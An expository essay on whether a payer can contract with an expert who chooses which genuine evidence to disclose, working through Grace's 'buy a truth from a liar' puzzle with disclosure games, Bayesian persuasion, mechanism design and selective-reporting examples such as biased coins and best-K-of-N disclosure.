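# Paying an expert who chooses which evidence to show: why the payer may not learn the truth

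## The problem: hiring someone whose evidence you cannot fully check

People who cannot work out an answer for themselves often hire someone who knows more. A patient pays a doctor for a diagnosis, and a company commissions a report on a rival it may buy. In the theory of disclosure, economists study what an informed person chooses to reveal and what a listener should conclude from it. In contract theory, they study how to design a payment so that the person who receives it does what the payer wants. Both theories apply when the expert being paid also decides which evidence the payer sees. It is unclear whether any payment can then get the expert to reveal the truth.

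The researcher and blogger Katja Grace describes the problem in a post called "How to buy a truth from a liar". Someone wants the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether open borders would destroy America or whether to follow a certain plan. An acquaintance has access to a lot of evidence, but the asker does not trust the acquaintance to show all of it. The asker can verify that any evidence shown is real, but the acquaintance chooses what to show and, with so much to choose from, can probably make a case for either answer. Grace writes that it appears the asker cannot learn from the acquaintance without looking into the evidence personally, because the asker has no way to pay more for the truth than for a falsehood. She then proposes a way around this apparent problem, which is to pay for each change of mind.

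The *principal* is the person who wants the answer and pays for it, and the *expert* is the informed person the principal hires. An *item* is one piece of evidence, which the principal can confirm is genuine once the expert shows it. The *shown set* is the set of items the expert shows the principal.

"Liar" is a stronger word than Grace's scenario requires. The expert cannot forge items, and so can deceive only by choosing which ones to show and by giving assurances the principal cannot test, such as that nothing else important exists. Grace also doesn't specify what the expert wants. Some experts have a *stake*, meaning they gain something besides the fee if the principal settles on a particular answer. For example, a roofer has a stake when a customer asks whether the roof needs replacing. An expert without a stake is less dangerous but still a problem, because if the fee is the same whatever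 the principal sees, the expert has no financial reason to prefer a representative selection to a lopsided one.

### Calling the tune and knowing the tune

Grace sums up the difficulty by altering the proverb "He who pays the piper calls the tune." People usually quote it to warn outsiders that whoever funds the work decides its content, so they should expect a consultant to reach the conclusion the client wanted. In Grace's version the payer "must know the tune", meaning that the payer has to be able to recognize a right answer. This is a problem even for a principal who has complete control over the fee and wants to hear only the truth. The natural rule is to pay the larger fee when the answer is right, but the principal does not know whether it is.

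Taken literally, the altered proverb is too strong. People may want to hear a tune they know, but they have no reason to buy an answer they already know, so if payment required prior knowledge, nobody could ever buy information. To pay for a right answer, a buyer needs to be able to recognise it, which can be far easier than finding it. The owner of a locked safe who doesn't know the combination can still tell whether the locksmith has found it, because the safe opens. Grace's difficulty therefore arises only for questions where checking an answer takes about as much work as finding the right one. The effect of open borders is plausibly such a question.

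### What the principal can check

A principal might want to check three separate things: that an item of evidence is genuine, that the set shown is complete, or that the answer is right. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of the theory of how people send and interpret signals, includes a small example that involves all three. A doctor hangs a framed degree in the office. The patient can reasonably assume that the degree is not forged, since doctors face large penalties for misrepresenting their credentials. But nobody requires the doctor to display every diploma, so the patient cannot tell what is missing. And a genuine degree, even from a famous school, does not prove that the doctor is good.

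In Grace's scenario, the principal can confirm only that the items shown are genuine. To check whether the expert has left anything out, the principal would need to know something about what the expert holds, such as a list of the items or at least their number. For example, a patient needs to know that every surgeon in the country has to sit a certain examination before they can ask for the certificate and draw a conclusion if the surgeon fails to produce it.

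To check the answer itself, the principal would need either an independent investigation or an *outcome*, a later event that the principal can see and that settles which answer was right. In both of Grace's examples, there may be no outcome. A country that keeps its borders closed never learns what opening them would have done. Similarly, the principal finds out whether the plan works only if it goes ahead. The expert's advice can influence that decision, so an expert who wants to avoid exposure has a reason to recommend against the plan.

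A principal can have either of these checks without the other. A client who hires a weather forecaster may never see the measurements but will still know by the next evening whether it rained. A judge may receive every document that either side has, and there may still be no later event that settles whether the defendant did it.

### Odds, and the verdict of all the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an item should move the principal, and the arithmetic is simplest with odds in place of probabilities. The odds of "yes" are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. An item's *likelihood ratio* is the probability of finding that item if the answer is yes, divided by the probability of finding it if the answer is no. The rule is then one multiplication:

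odds after seeing the item = odds before × likelihood ratio

With several items of evidence, the principal multiplies by each item's ratio, if the items are independent of one another once the answer is fixed.

*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay on selective reporting, considers a coin that is biased towards either heads or tails and lands on its favoured side two times in three. A head is twice as probable if the coin favours heads, so its likelihood ratio is 2, and the ratio for a tail is ½. Someone flips the coin ten times, and a reporter mentions three flips, all heads, to a listener who began with even odds. If the reporter always mentions the fourth, sixth and ninth flips, however they land, the listener can treat them like flips seen at first hand. The odds that the coin favours heads become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, or 8:1, a probability of about 0.89. If the reporter instead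 mentions every head and no tails, the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails. Those seven multiply the odds by 1/128, which brings them to 1:16, a probability of about 0.06. The essay also measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds, so the listener can add pieces of evidence instead of multiplying ratios. Three heads add three bits, and seven tails subtract seven.

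The reported flips are genuine and the same in both cases, but the reporter chose them by a different rule in each. To reach the figure of 1:16, the listener has to know which rule the reporter used and that there were ten flips.

The same ten flips show how strongly the expert can argue for either side, as Grace remarked. If the principal takes items at face value, seeing only the three heads gives odds of 8:1 for heads, and seeing only the seven tails gives 128:1 for tails. All ten flips together give 16:1 for tails. Those last odds determine the *full-evidence verdict*, the answer the principal would reach after seeing every item the expert holds.

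The full-evidence verdict can differ from the truth. Odds of 16:1 for tails leave about one chance in seventeen that the coin favours heads. A coin that favours heads will produce more tails than heads in roughly 8 out of 100 runs of ten flips, and in those runs an expert who shows every flip leads a principal who started at even odds to the wrong answer. Conversely, if the coin in the example does favour heads, the expert who hid seven tails misled the principal about the evidence but left the principal with a true belief. The verdict also depends on where the principal starts. Someone who began at 32:1 for heads would still favour heads, at 2:1, after seeing all ten flips.

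A payment scheme can be judged by whether it leads the principal to the full-evidence verdict, meaning the one they would reach if they saw everything the expert has, or by whether it leads them to the truth. Better disclosure can at most bring the principal to the full-evidence verdict. How often that verdict is true depends on the quality and quantity of the expert's evidence, which disclosure cannot improve.

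### Equilibrium

How the principal should interpret an item depends on how the expert chooses what to show, and the expert's best choice depends on how the principal will interpret it. Game theorists handle this circularity by looking for an equilibrium. Sobel defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others. Here, this means that the expert cannot gain by showing something different, given how the principal interprets what is shown. It also means that the principal takes the best action given beliefs that match how the expert actually chooses, and that these beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

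Suppose the expert benefits if the principal concludes "heads", and the principal treats whatever flips the expert shows as a random sample. The expert's best response is to show the heads and hide the tails. The flips are then not a random sample, so the principal's beliefs don't match what the expert does, and this is not an equilibrium. Now suppose the principal knows there were ten flips and counts every missing one as a tail. The expert does best to show every head, because a hidden head would be counted as a tail, and the principal's count is accurate. This is an equilibrium. If three flips were heads and seven were tails, the principal sees only the three heads but reaches the same verdict as if the expert had shown all ten flips.

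A game can have several equilibria, and the listener may learn everything in some and nothing in others. The definition of equilibrium alone does not determine which one will occur. It also requires only that the players' strategies and beliefs be consistent with one another, so experiments are needed to test whether real people reason their way to an equilibrium.

### Two neighbouring problems

Grace's scenario resembles two others that economists have studied, but their results do not automatically apply to it. One is *cheap talk*, in which the listener can verify nothing and the speaker can send a false message as easily as a true one. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a better-informed sender whose message leads a receiver to take an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only a range within which the private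 information lies. An adviser who would like the client to spend somewhat more than the client would choose might credibly convey "low" or "high", but not an exact figure, because the client would expect the adviser to inflate it. When interests conflict sharply enough, the messages convey no information.

Grace's principal is in a stronger position, since the items are real. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, sorts most theoretical work on direct communication into cheap talk and *verifiable disclosure*. In verifiable disclosure, a line of research that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, people can withhold information but cannot lie, as in Grace's scenario. Kartik regards the two as ends of a continuum, because in practice people can usually misrepresent what they know if they accept some burden, such as the risk of an audit or the labour of falsifying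 accounts. Perfect verification is therefore an idealisation that favours the principal, since an expert who could also forge items easily would be harder to deal with.

Kartik also points out that when the conflict of interest is large, the standard predictions are that the listener learns nothing in cheap-talk games and everything in verifiable-disclosure games. The second prediction is hard to reconcile with Grace's pessimism. The ten flips suggest that much of the disagreement depends on how much the principal knows about what evidence the expert has.

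The other related model is *Bayesian persuasion*, in which the sender commits in advance to what the receiver will learn. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates it with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the facts and a judge who wants the just verdict. Both start with a 30 per cent probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must by law report the full result. The best investigation for the prosecutor gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people get this result. A judge who sees it therefore puts the probability of guilt at 50 per cent, which in the model is just enough to convict. The judge reasons correctly and still convicts 60 per cent of defendants while knowing that 70 per cent are innocent.

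The judge can do this calculation because the judge knows how the investigation was designed and the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal the result. Grace's expert has not committed to a rule for selecting evidence. The expert looks at all the items before choosing which to show, so the principal has to guess the rule.

The two problems also differ in the role of money. Kamenica (2019) contrasts persuasion, which works by providing information, with incentives such as contingent payments, which change what a person wants to do. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor cannot pay the judge and so can only persuade, and the judge pays the prosecutor nothing. In Grace's scenario, the expert also influences the principal through information, and the principal can use the fee to influence the expert. But the principal must set the fee's terms before knowing the answer, and can make it depend only on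 things both of them will be able to see.

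## The argument step by step: pay can follow only what the payer sees

Grace's difficulty is easier to test as an argument with numbered premises:

1. The principal sees only the shown set.
2. Whichever answer is true, the expert can find a shown set that supports "yes" and another that supports "no".
3. No outcome arrives before the principal has to pay.
4. The fee can depend only on what the principal observes.

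It seems to follow that no contract can pay the expert more for a true answer than for a false one. A *contract* here is any rule that the payer and the expert agree on before the expert reports, and that sets a payment for each thing the expert might show or say.

Economists often pass over the premise that a fee can depend only on what the payer sees. Bull and Watson (2004), in *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, point out that models of contracts usually begin with a list of facts that a court can verify, then let payments depend on those facts however the parties like. A real court acts on the evidence that the parties choose to present. If nobody can present evidence that settles what open borders would do, the expert cannot rely on a clause promising a bonus "if the answer is correct". A clause ordering the expert to show everything has a similar weakness. Bull and Watson note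 that in legal discovery, where one side in a lawsuit demands documents from the other, the court cannot tell a party who is hiding a document from one who never had it.

The other premises don't always hold. The principal can sometimes work out what evidence the expert left out, the expert can run out of evidence for the wrong answer, and an outcome can become known later.

### Eight items, when the principal can examine three

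Suppose the expert holds eight items of evidence. If the answer is yes, five support yes and three support no. If the answer is no, the numbers are reversed. Items on the same side are interchangeable, so the principal learns nothing from which of the "yes" items the expert picks. Both people know these numbers, but only the expert knows the answer. The principal initially considers the two answers equally likely and has time to examine three items.

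Whether the answer is yes or no, the expert can show any mix of up to three items, because even the scarcer side has three. There are ten such mixes, from no items to three on the same side.

Some of these sets are quite persuasive at face value. There are 56 ways to pick three items out of eight. If the answer is yes, 10 of those picks are all "yes" items, and if the answer is no, only 1 is. A principal who took three "yes" items for a random draw would therefore move from even odds to 10:1 for yes. But the expert can show three "yes" items just as easily when the answer is no.

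The items are all genuine, but they can be available whichever answer is true. Bull and Watson illustrate this problem with a debtor who has to show that a debt has been paid. The debtor can produce a cancelled cheque only if the payment took place, but may be able to find a friend to testify that it did whether or not it did. They call documents "hard evidence" only if they exist in some states of the world and not in others. By that definition, three "yes" items are no harder than the friend's testimony.

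### The proof

Call everything the expert shows and says a report. Let R(yes) be the set of reports that the expert can make if the answer is yes, and R(no) the set if the answer is no. A contract assigns a payment w(r) to each report r. The most the expert can earn is then

- the maximum of w(r) over R(yes), if the answer is yes
- the maximum of w(r) over R(no), if the answer is no

When the principal can examine only three items, R(yes) and R(no) are the same set, so the most the expert can earn is the same whether the answer is yes or no. If one report pays strictly more than every other, an expert who wants the money makes that report whatever the answer is. The principal therefore learns nothing from the report and stays at even odds.

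Three simple contracts show how this works. The expert has no stake, and the amounts are in dollars.

| Contract | Most the expert can earn if the answer is yes | Most the expert can earn if the answer is no | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of 100 | 100 | 100 | Anything, since every report earns the same |
| 100, plus 50 for answering "yes" | 150 | 150 | Answers "yes" in both worlds |
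| 40 for each item | 120 | 120 | Shows three items, in any mix |

The fee per item does get the principal more evidence, but the expert still decides which evidence.

More elaborate contracts fail for the same reason. If the principal offers a menu of contracts, the expert's choice from it is part of the report. If the contract includes a lottery, w(r) becomes the average payment. If the principal questions the expert over several rounds, "report" means the expert's whole plan for the conversation. Any plan the expert can carry out in one world is also possible in the other.

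The proof works only if what the expert gains or loses by making a given report does not depend on which answer is true, a premise missing from Grace's version. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) notes that a principal can tell apart people with different private information when they can send different messages, or when they have different preferences or costs. A doctor advising a sister on an operation would suffer if the advice turned out badly for her. That gives the doctor a reason to say different things depending on whether the operation would help, even though the sister could not have created that reason by contract.

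### When the principal can examine four

The proof requires that every report possible in one world also be possible in the other. This is a stronger condition than Grace's premise about making a case for either answer. Her premise can be true when the stronger condition is false, and a contract can then work.

If the principal examines four items instead of three, the expert can still make a case for either answer. For example, three "yes" items and one "no" item give odds of 6:1 for yes if the principal takes them for a random draw, and the expert can show that set whether the answer is yes or no. But the expert can show four "yes" items only if the answer is yes, and four "no" items only if it is no. Of the fourteen mixes possible in each world, thirteen are possible in both.

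The principal can base a contract on the one that differs by paying the fee of 100 only if the expert shows four items on the side the expert names. The expert can then earn the fee only by naming the correct answer, so the principal reaches the full-evidence verdict after examining half the evidence. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026) explain this reasoning, which is standard in the literature on evidence, in *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*. If only certain types of person can present a message, anyone who presents it proves that they are one of those types.

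This contract works better than the fee per item. If the expert were paid 40 for each of four items, they could show two from each side in either world, and the principal would learn nothing about the answer. Under a fee per item, the principal can reliably identify the answer only if they can examine at least seven items. The wrong side has at most three, so any seven must include at least four from the right side.

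However, the principal has to know that the wrong side never has more than three items. Someone asking about open borders is unlikely to know how much genuine but misleading evidence there is. The number of items the principal must examine also grows with the amount of evidence. If the expert holds 500 items for the true answer and 300 for the false one, the proportions are the same as before, but the principal has to examine 301 items to be sure. Grace's expert has "a lot of evidence", so the principal may well be unable to examine enough of it.

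### A flat fee and an expert with no stake

The proof shows that the principal who can examine only three items cannot reward the truth, but may still hear it. Under a flat fee of 100, an expert with no stake loses nothing by naming the true answer and showing three items that support it. If the principal expects this and believes the report, honest reporting is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for the expert to say "yes" every time and for the principal to ignore the answer.

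A very slight preference for honesty is enough to favour the first of these. In what Hart and colleagues call truth-leaning, an agent who would get the same reward for part of the truth as for the whole truth reveals the whole truth. They also assume a small probability that the whole truth comes out. Their agent can always reveal everything, whereas here the expert has to convey most of it in words, but the preference for honesty breaks the tie in the same way. Truth-leaning is less dependable when the agent cares what the listener decides. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, shows that a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist if the listener chooses from a finite list of actions, such as yes or no.

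A stake in the decision can easily outweigh a slight preference for honesty. Suppose the expert gains 20 if the principal settles on yes, and would give up 5 to avoid lying. Under a flat fee, an expert who knows the answer is no will still say "yes", because 20 is more than 5. A principal who believed that report would be wrong whenever the answer is no.

The principal could try to cancel the stake by paying 20 more for "no". If the amount is exactly right, the expert is again indifferent apart from the preference for honesty, and so tells the truth. Because that preference is worth 5, any premium between 15 and 25 will work. At 30, the expert says "no" whatever the answer is. The principal therefore has to know the stake to within about the value the expert places on honesty, and if the expert places no value on it, the principal has to know the stake exactly.

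### The cost of studying the question

So far the expert has known the answer from the start, but often the principal is paying for someone to find it out. Suppose finding out takes work that the expert would not do for less than 30. In the example with three items, the expert can skip the work, show three "yes" items and say "yes". Studying would reveal which world the expert is in, but the most the expert can earn is the same in both, so knowing this can't raise the fee. This is true of every contract in that example, including the flat fee, however easy the work is. An honest expert who doesn't know the answer might still give one or might admit to not knowing, but neither helps the principal much.

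Firms face a similar conflict between honesty and effort. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) considers workers whose pay depends on a supervisor's subjective evaluation. These workers have a reason to agree with the supervisor, so the firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep them honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and truth in that setting. But the supervisor in these models has an opinion to compare with the worker's report, and Grace's principal may have none.

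*Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) treats such comparisons more generally. The principal can base pay on a noisy signal about the true state of the world, but not on the state itself. It can induce the expert to acquire a given kind of information only if the signal allows the right marginal reward for it. A signal unrelated to the state would therefore give the expert no reason to study. At the other extreme, *Buying Opinions* (2022) covers the case where the true state eventually becomes visible and the fee can depend on it.

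The principal can benefit when gathering evidence takes effort. Suppose the eight items sit in eight closed files, and opening each file takes the expert some effort. The contract offers a fee for three items supporting whichever answer the expert names. An expert with no stake in the answer will open files at random until three of them point the same way, and then stop. The true answer has five items and the false one has three, so the true side gets to three first with probability 46/56, or about 82 per cent. The possible reports are the same in both worlds, but a report in favour of the true answer takes less work on average. An expert with a large enough stake in "yes" would keep opening files until three "yes" items turned up.

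The principal can do better still if there is conclusive evidence to find. In *Brave New Data* (2026), an expert has a private estimate of how probable each answer is, and chooses which answer to look for and how hard to look. A successful search produces a certificate that proves the answer, and only the true answer has a certificate. The principal never observes the answer directly, and the wage depends only on the expert's initial report and on whether the expert then shows a certificate. Suppose the expert thinks "yes" is 80 per cent probable and has an even chance of finding any certificate that exists. Looking for "yes" then succeeds with probability 0.4, and looking for "no" with probability 0.1. If the wage is the same for both certificates, the expert looks for "yes". If the wage for a "no" certificate is more than four times as high, the expert looks for "no", despite thinking "yes"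 is more likely.

### What contract theory requires of the evidence

The examples so far belong to a larger theory that began with Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986). In their model, an agent has private information, and the truth limits which messages the agent can send. They asked when the *revelation principle* holds in this setting. According to this principle, anything a contract can achieve can also be achieved by one under which everyone reports honestly.

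It can fail, as their own example shows. Strausz (2017) works through that example again in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*. The agent can be weak, middling or strong. A weak agent can claim to be weak or middling, a middling agent can claim to be middling or strong, and a strong agent can claim only to be strong. All three want the larger of two rewards, and the principal wants to give it to the middling and strong agents but not to the weak one. The principal can do this by giving the larger reward only to agents who claim to be strong. The middling agent then exaggerates and gets it, while the weak agent cannot make the claim. The principal cannot do this with honest reports, because a claim to be middling would also have to earn the larger reward, and the weak agent would then make that claim.

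Green and Laffont rule out such cases with the *nested range condition*, which requires that if one type can pass for a second, and the second can pass for a third, then the first can also pass for the third. The example violates this condition because a weak agent can pass for middling and a middling agent for strong, but a weak agent cannot pass for strong. With only two types the condition always holds, so when the expert's evidence can take only two forms, one for each answer, the principal gains nothing by considering contracts that encourage exaggeration.

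Bull and Watson give a condition for when pay can differ between two states of the world. In their model, two parties both know the truth, and a court moves money from one to the other based on the documents they present. A party can receive more in state A than in state B only if that party has a document in A that does not exist in B, or the other party has a document in B that does not exist in A. Grace's principal has no documents, so the expert can earn more when the answer is yes than when it is no only if the expert can show something in the first case that they can't show in the second.

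This condition applies to each direction separately. In a variant of the example, the expert holds five "yes" items and three "no" items if the answer is yes, but only three of each if the answer is no. The principal can examine four. The expert can show everything when the answer is yes that they could show when it is no, so no contract can pay more for a true "no" than for a true "yes". As Hart and colleagues put it, someone with more evidence can pretend to have less, but not the other way round. The principal can still learn the answer by offering a bonus for four "yes" items and concluding "no" if they do not appear. But a true "no" then pays less than a true "yes", and an expert deciding whether to take the job will notice this.

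### Evenly balanced evidence

With more than two possible states, what the expert can prove may depend on what the principal asks for. Suppose the earlier example, with eight items of which the principal can examine only four, has a third possible state in which four items are "yes" and four are "no". An expert with this balanced evidence can show four "yes" items, but so can an expert who has five "yes" items. The same is true of "no" items. Showing all eight would prove the balance, but the principal can't examine that many.

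Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, call evidence *normal* if in every state a person can show something that distinguishes that state as well as anything else they could show. Evidence is always normal when people are free to show everything they have. Bull and Watson think the condition commonly holds in practice, but they repeat a suggestion from earlier work that time limits, such as those in a debate, might violate it. The four-item limit does violate it here, because each set that the expert with balanced evidence can show is also available to an expert with lopsided evidence.

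Therefore, no contract under which the expert submits a single report can reliably identify the balanced case. The report that earns the most in that case is also available in one of the lopsided cases, and it earns the most there too because the expert has fewer alternatives. Bull and Watson show that a staged process can help, in which the person first makes a claim, then receives a message, and only then chooses what evidence to present.

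A coin toss can serve as the message. An expert who claims "mostly yes" or "mostly no" earns 100 for showing four items on that side. An expert who claims "balanced" must show four items on a side chosen by the coin toss, and earns 150 for succeeding and nothing for failing. If the evidence is balanced, the expert can always succeed, so claiming "balanced" pays more than the other claims. If there are five items on one side and three on the other, the expert who claims "balanced" succeeds only half the time and earns 75 on average, so the true claim pays more. The principal still examines only four items. If the principal could examine only three, the coin toss wouldn't help, because every expert could show three items on either side.

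### Evidence that only makes an answer more probable

All these contracts rely on a set of evidence that the expert could not show in one of the worlds. Real evidence is rarely so clear-cut. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, describe a man accused of robbing a shop at ten in the evening. A surveillance video places him at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. The video is more likely to exist if he is innocent, but he could still have driven to the shop in time.

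The main example changes in the same way if five and three are only averages. Suppose that each of the eight items independently has a five-in-eight chance of supporting the true answer, and that the principal again pays the fee if the expert shows four items supporting the answer the expert names. In about 65 cases out of 100, only the true answer has at least four supporting items, and the contract works as before. In about 21, each answer has exactly four, and the expert can collect the fee for naming either one. In the remaining 14, only the false answer has at least four, so the expert earns the fee by naming it, and it is also the full-evidence verdict.

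## How much can be learned from evidence someone else selected

A principal who cannot reward the truth may still learn something from the items an expert shows. If the expert has a stake in one answer and shows whatever favours it, what the principal can conclude depends on how the expert picks the items, how many the expert holds and how many the principal can examine.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) with the biased coin described earlier. A speaker flips it ten times and reports three flips that came up heads. Yudkowsky argues that the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

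### Three heads under three reporting rules

If the speaker picked the three flips at random and would have reported them however they landed, the probability that the coin favours heads is still 8/9, or about 0.89.

Now suppose the speaker wants the listener to believe "heads", has time to report only three flips, and reports three heads whenever the ten flips contain that many. From such a report, the listener learns only that there were at least three heads. The probability of at least three heads in ten flips is 0.997 for a coin that favours heads and 0.701 for one that favours tails. The likelihood ratio is 0.997/0.701, or about 1.42, and the probability that the coin favours heads is about 0.59.

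A speaker with the same aim but no time limit might report every head, which lowers the probability to the earlier figure of 1/17, or about 0.06.

The speaker who stops at three heads and the speaker who reports every head have the same motive, and both show three genuine heads. The listener ends up slightly in favour of heads with the first speaker but strongly in favour of tails with the second, because the limit of three lets the first speaker hide the tails.

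The limit also lets the speaker choose which side to argue. Ten flips contain at least three heads and at least three tails in about 70 per cent of runs, whichever way the coin is biased. In those runs, a speaker who can report three flips can make an equally strong case for either answer, as Grace supposed. With 100 flips, the speaker can practically always do so. A coin that favours tails produces fewer than three heads in only about three runs in a quadrillion, so three heads chosen from 100 flips leave the listener at even odds.

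Yudkowsky argues that a listener should update not just on the reported fact but also on the fact that a speaker following a certain rule reported it. His example is the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host then opens another door and reveals an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room whichever rule the host follows, but the best response depends on the rule. If the host always opens a door that the contestant did not pick and that has an empty room behind it, the contestant should switch to the other closed door, which hides the prize two times in three. If the host always opens door two, whatever is behind it, the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize. If the host opens a door only when the contestant's first choice was right, the contestant should stay.

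Yudkowsky warns against using this reasoning as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. People who have already taken sides on a question probably know the best arguments for their own side, so hearing an argument against it gives them no reason to infer that there is unseen evidence in their favour. Selected evidence is also still evidence. Three heads picked from ten flips still favour heads, though far less than they appear to.

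### Knowing the rule may not be enough

In the coin example, a listener who knows the speaker's rule can interpret the evidence with a few lines of arithmetic. Abram Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) that in other cases the calculation can be impossible, even for a listener who follows Bayes' rule perfectly and can predict what the speaker will say next.

A rough version of the argument starts with a speaker who recites the theorems of arithmetic in the order a short computer program proves them. A listener who knows the program can predict the next statement by running it. If the listener also believes the speaker never says anything false, then to be consistent the listener must accept every statement the speaker will ever recite and reject its negation. But logicians have proved that no algorithm can separate all the provable statements of arithmetic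 from all the refutable ones. So a listener whose beliefs a computer could calculate cannot have the beliefs Bayes' rule requires, even though the speaker is honest and predictable.

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that someone can manipulate a mathematician's beliefs by choosing which true theorems to prove. It models those beliefs as a probability distribution that a computer can calculate. The result depends on how the mathematician updates the beliefs, and a note added later reports a way to avoid the manipulation.

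These difficulties arise from statements with endless logical consequences. A principal who sees a limited number of items, each of known strength, can calculate what to conclude from them. Economists who study selected evidence usually assume this simpler case, so their results show what a principal could learn if calculation were no obstacle.

### Showing the best K of N items

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and a buyer who can take in only K of them. The salesman can withhold data but not misreport it, and he earns more commission the more the buyer purchases. The pieces of data are independent given the product's quality, and a higher reading is always better news about that quality.

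Milgrom proved that this game has an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the K most favourable items. The buyer accepts these as genuine and assumes that every other item is no better than the worst one shown. If the salesman shows fewer than K, the buyer assumes the missing items are all as bad as possible.

Suppose the salesman has test scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the buyer can look at two. If the salesman shows the 9 and the 8, the buyer concludes that the other two scores are at most 8. Showing the 9 and the 6 would present a worse score and also lead the buyer to conclude that the hidden scores are at most 6. Showing only the 9 would be worse still, so the salesman has no reason to show anything but the best two. The buyer's conclusion about the hidden scores is correct but vague, because they could be two 8s or two 1s.

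How vague it is depends on N and K. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) adapts Milgrom's model to items that can take only a limited number of values, such as heads and tails or the grades A to D. For a given N, the principal learns at least as much when K is larger, because the best four items include the best three. But if K stays fixed while N grows, what the principal learns eventually falls to zero. As long as the best grade is possible whichever answer is true, an expert with enough items will almost certainly have K items with that grade, and will show those whatever the truth is.

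### Why a larger pool can help at first

The fall to zero need not be steady. Fishman and Hagerty (1990) had already found this in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* for an expert who shows a single item that can take one of two values. The coin example shows how it happens when the expert can show three flips. In the table, the expert wants the principal to believe "heads" and shows as many heads as possible, up to three. The principal knows the number of flips and names whichever bias is more probable.

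| Flips the expert holds | Probability that the coin favours heads, after three heads | How often the principal names the right bias |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 74% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.59 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 50% |

The principal does better when the expert chooses three of five flips to show than when the expert has only three and must show them all. Three is a majority of five, so the expert can show three heads only if most of the flips were heads. The principal therefore examines three flips but reaches the same verdict as if all five had been shown. Three flips picked at random from the five would give the right answer only 74 per cent of the time. But when the expert chooses from ten or more flips, the principal would do better with three picked at random.

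Farina and colleagues describe two opposing effects of a larger pool of evidence. An expert with the weaker case is more likely to have good items to show, so good items are weaker evidence (the imitation effect). But an expert who still shows poor items must have had nothing better, so poor items are stronger evidence that the case is weak (the revelation effect). In the coin example, an expert who has three flips and shows two heads and a tail moves the odds to 2:1 for heads. If the expert can find only two heads in five flips, the odds are 2:1 for tails, and with ten flips they are 64:1 for tails. As the pool grows, such a poor showing becomes more conclusive but rarer. With 100 flips it practically never happens, so only the imitation effect remains.

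### Measurements without a ceiling

Learning falls to zero in these examples because there is a best possible item. Once an expert can fill the shown set with heads, the payer can't tell a strong case from a weak one. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) study items that can take any value on a continuous scale, and find that selection can then increase what the payer learns.

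In the simplest case, each item is a measurement that equals the true value plus a random error, and the evaluator sees only the highest of N measurements. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of ten measurements then exceeds the true value by about 1.5 on average, and an evaluator who knows that there were ten can correct for this by subtracting 1.5. The remaining error comes from how much the highest measurement varies from one batch of ten to the next, and its standard deviation is only about 0.59. The highest of ten is therefore more precise, after the correction, than a measurement picked at random. With 100 measurements the standard deviation falls to about 0.43, and as N grows without limit, the evaluator learns the true value exactly.

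Whether selection helps the evaluator depends on how the measurement errors are distributed. Under a normal distribution, large positive errors are so rare that the highest measurements in different batches tend to be close together, which helps the evaluator. An exponential distribution has a longer upper tail. The highest of ten measurements then has a standard deviation of about 1.24, compared with 1 for a random measurement, so the evaluator is worse off. Di Tillio and colleagues also identify a distribution between these two, the Gumbel distribution, under which selection raises the measurement by a fixed amount and makes no difference to the evaluator.

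They also show that selecting high measurements and selecting low ones cannot both be harmful. If someone takes two measurements and tosses a coin to decide whether to show the higher or the lower, an evaluator who doesn't know the result of the toss has, in effect, a single random measurement. Learning the result gives the evaluator extra information, so it cannot leave them worse off. The higher of two measurements and the lower of two therefore cannot both be less informative than a random one. If errors are symmetric around the true value, as they are for the normal distribution, the two cases are mirror images, so neither can be harmful in every case.

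A principal with little time to read might therefore want the expert to select the evidence. Di Tillio and colleagues find that when extra measurements are cheap to gather and the errors are normal, the best design for the principal must include selection by the expert. For example, an examiner who can mark only one answer may learn more by letting the candidate choose the question from a large batch.

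However, the evaluator must know how many items the expert chose from. If the expert picked the highest of 100 measurements and the evaluator corrects for ten, the estimate will be too high by about one standard deviation of the original errors. The evaluator must also be able to tell how strongly each item supports an answer. An evaluator who can only sort items into "supports yes" and "supports no" faces the same problem as with coin flips.

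### When the principal does not know how much the expert has

Grace's principal knows that the acquaintance has a lot of evidence, but not how much. Milgrom suggested treating the amount, N, as a random number that the buyer cannot verify, but did not pursue the idea. Gao takes it up in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), where the receiver cannot tell how much data the sender had or whether the sender left any out. A nearly optimal strategy for the sender is to claim a state of the world, possibly better than the true one, and show a large body of data that looks typical of that state.

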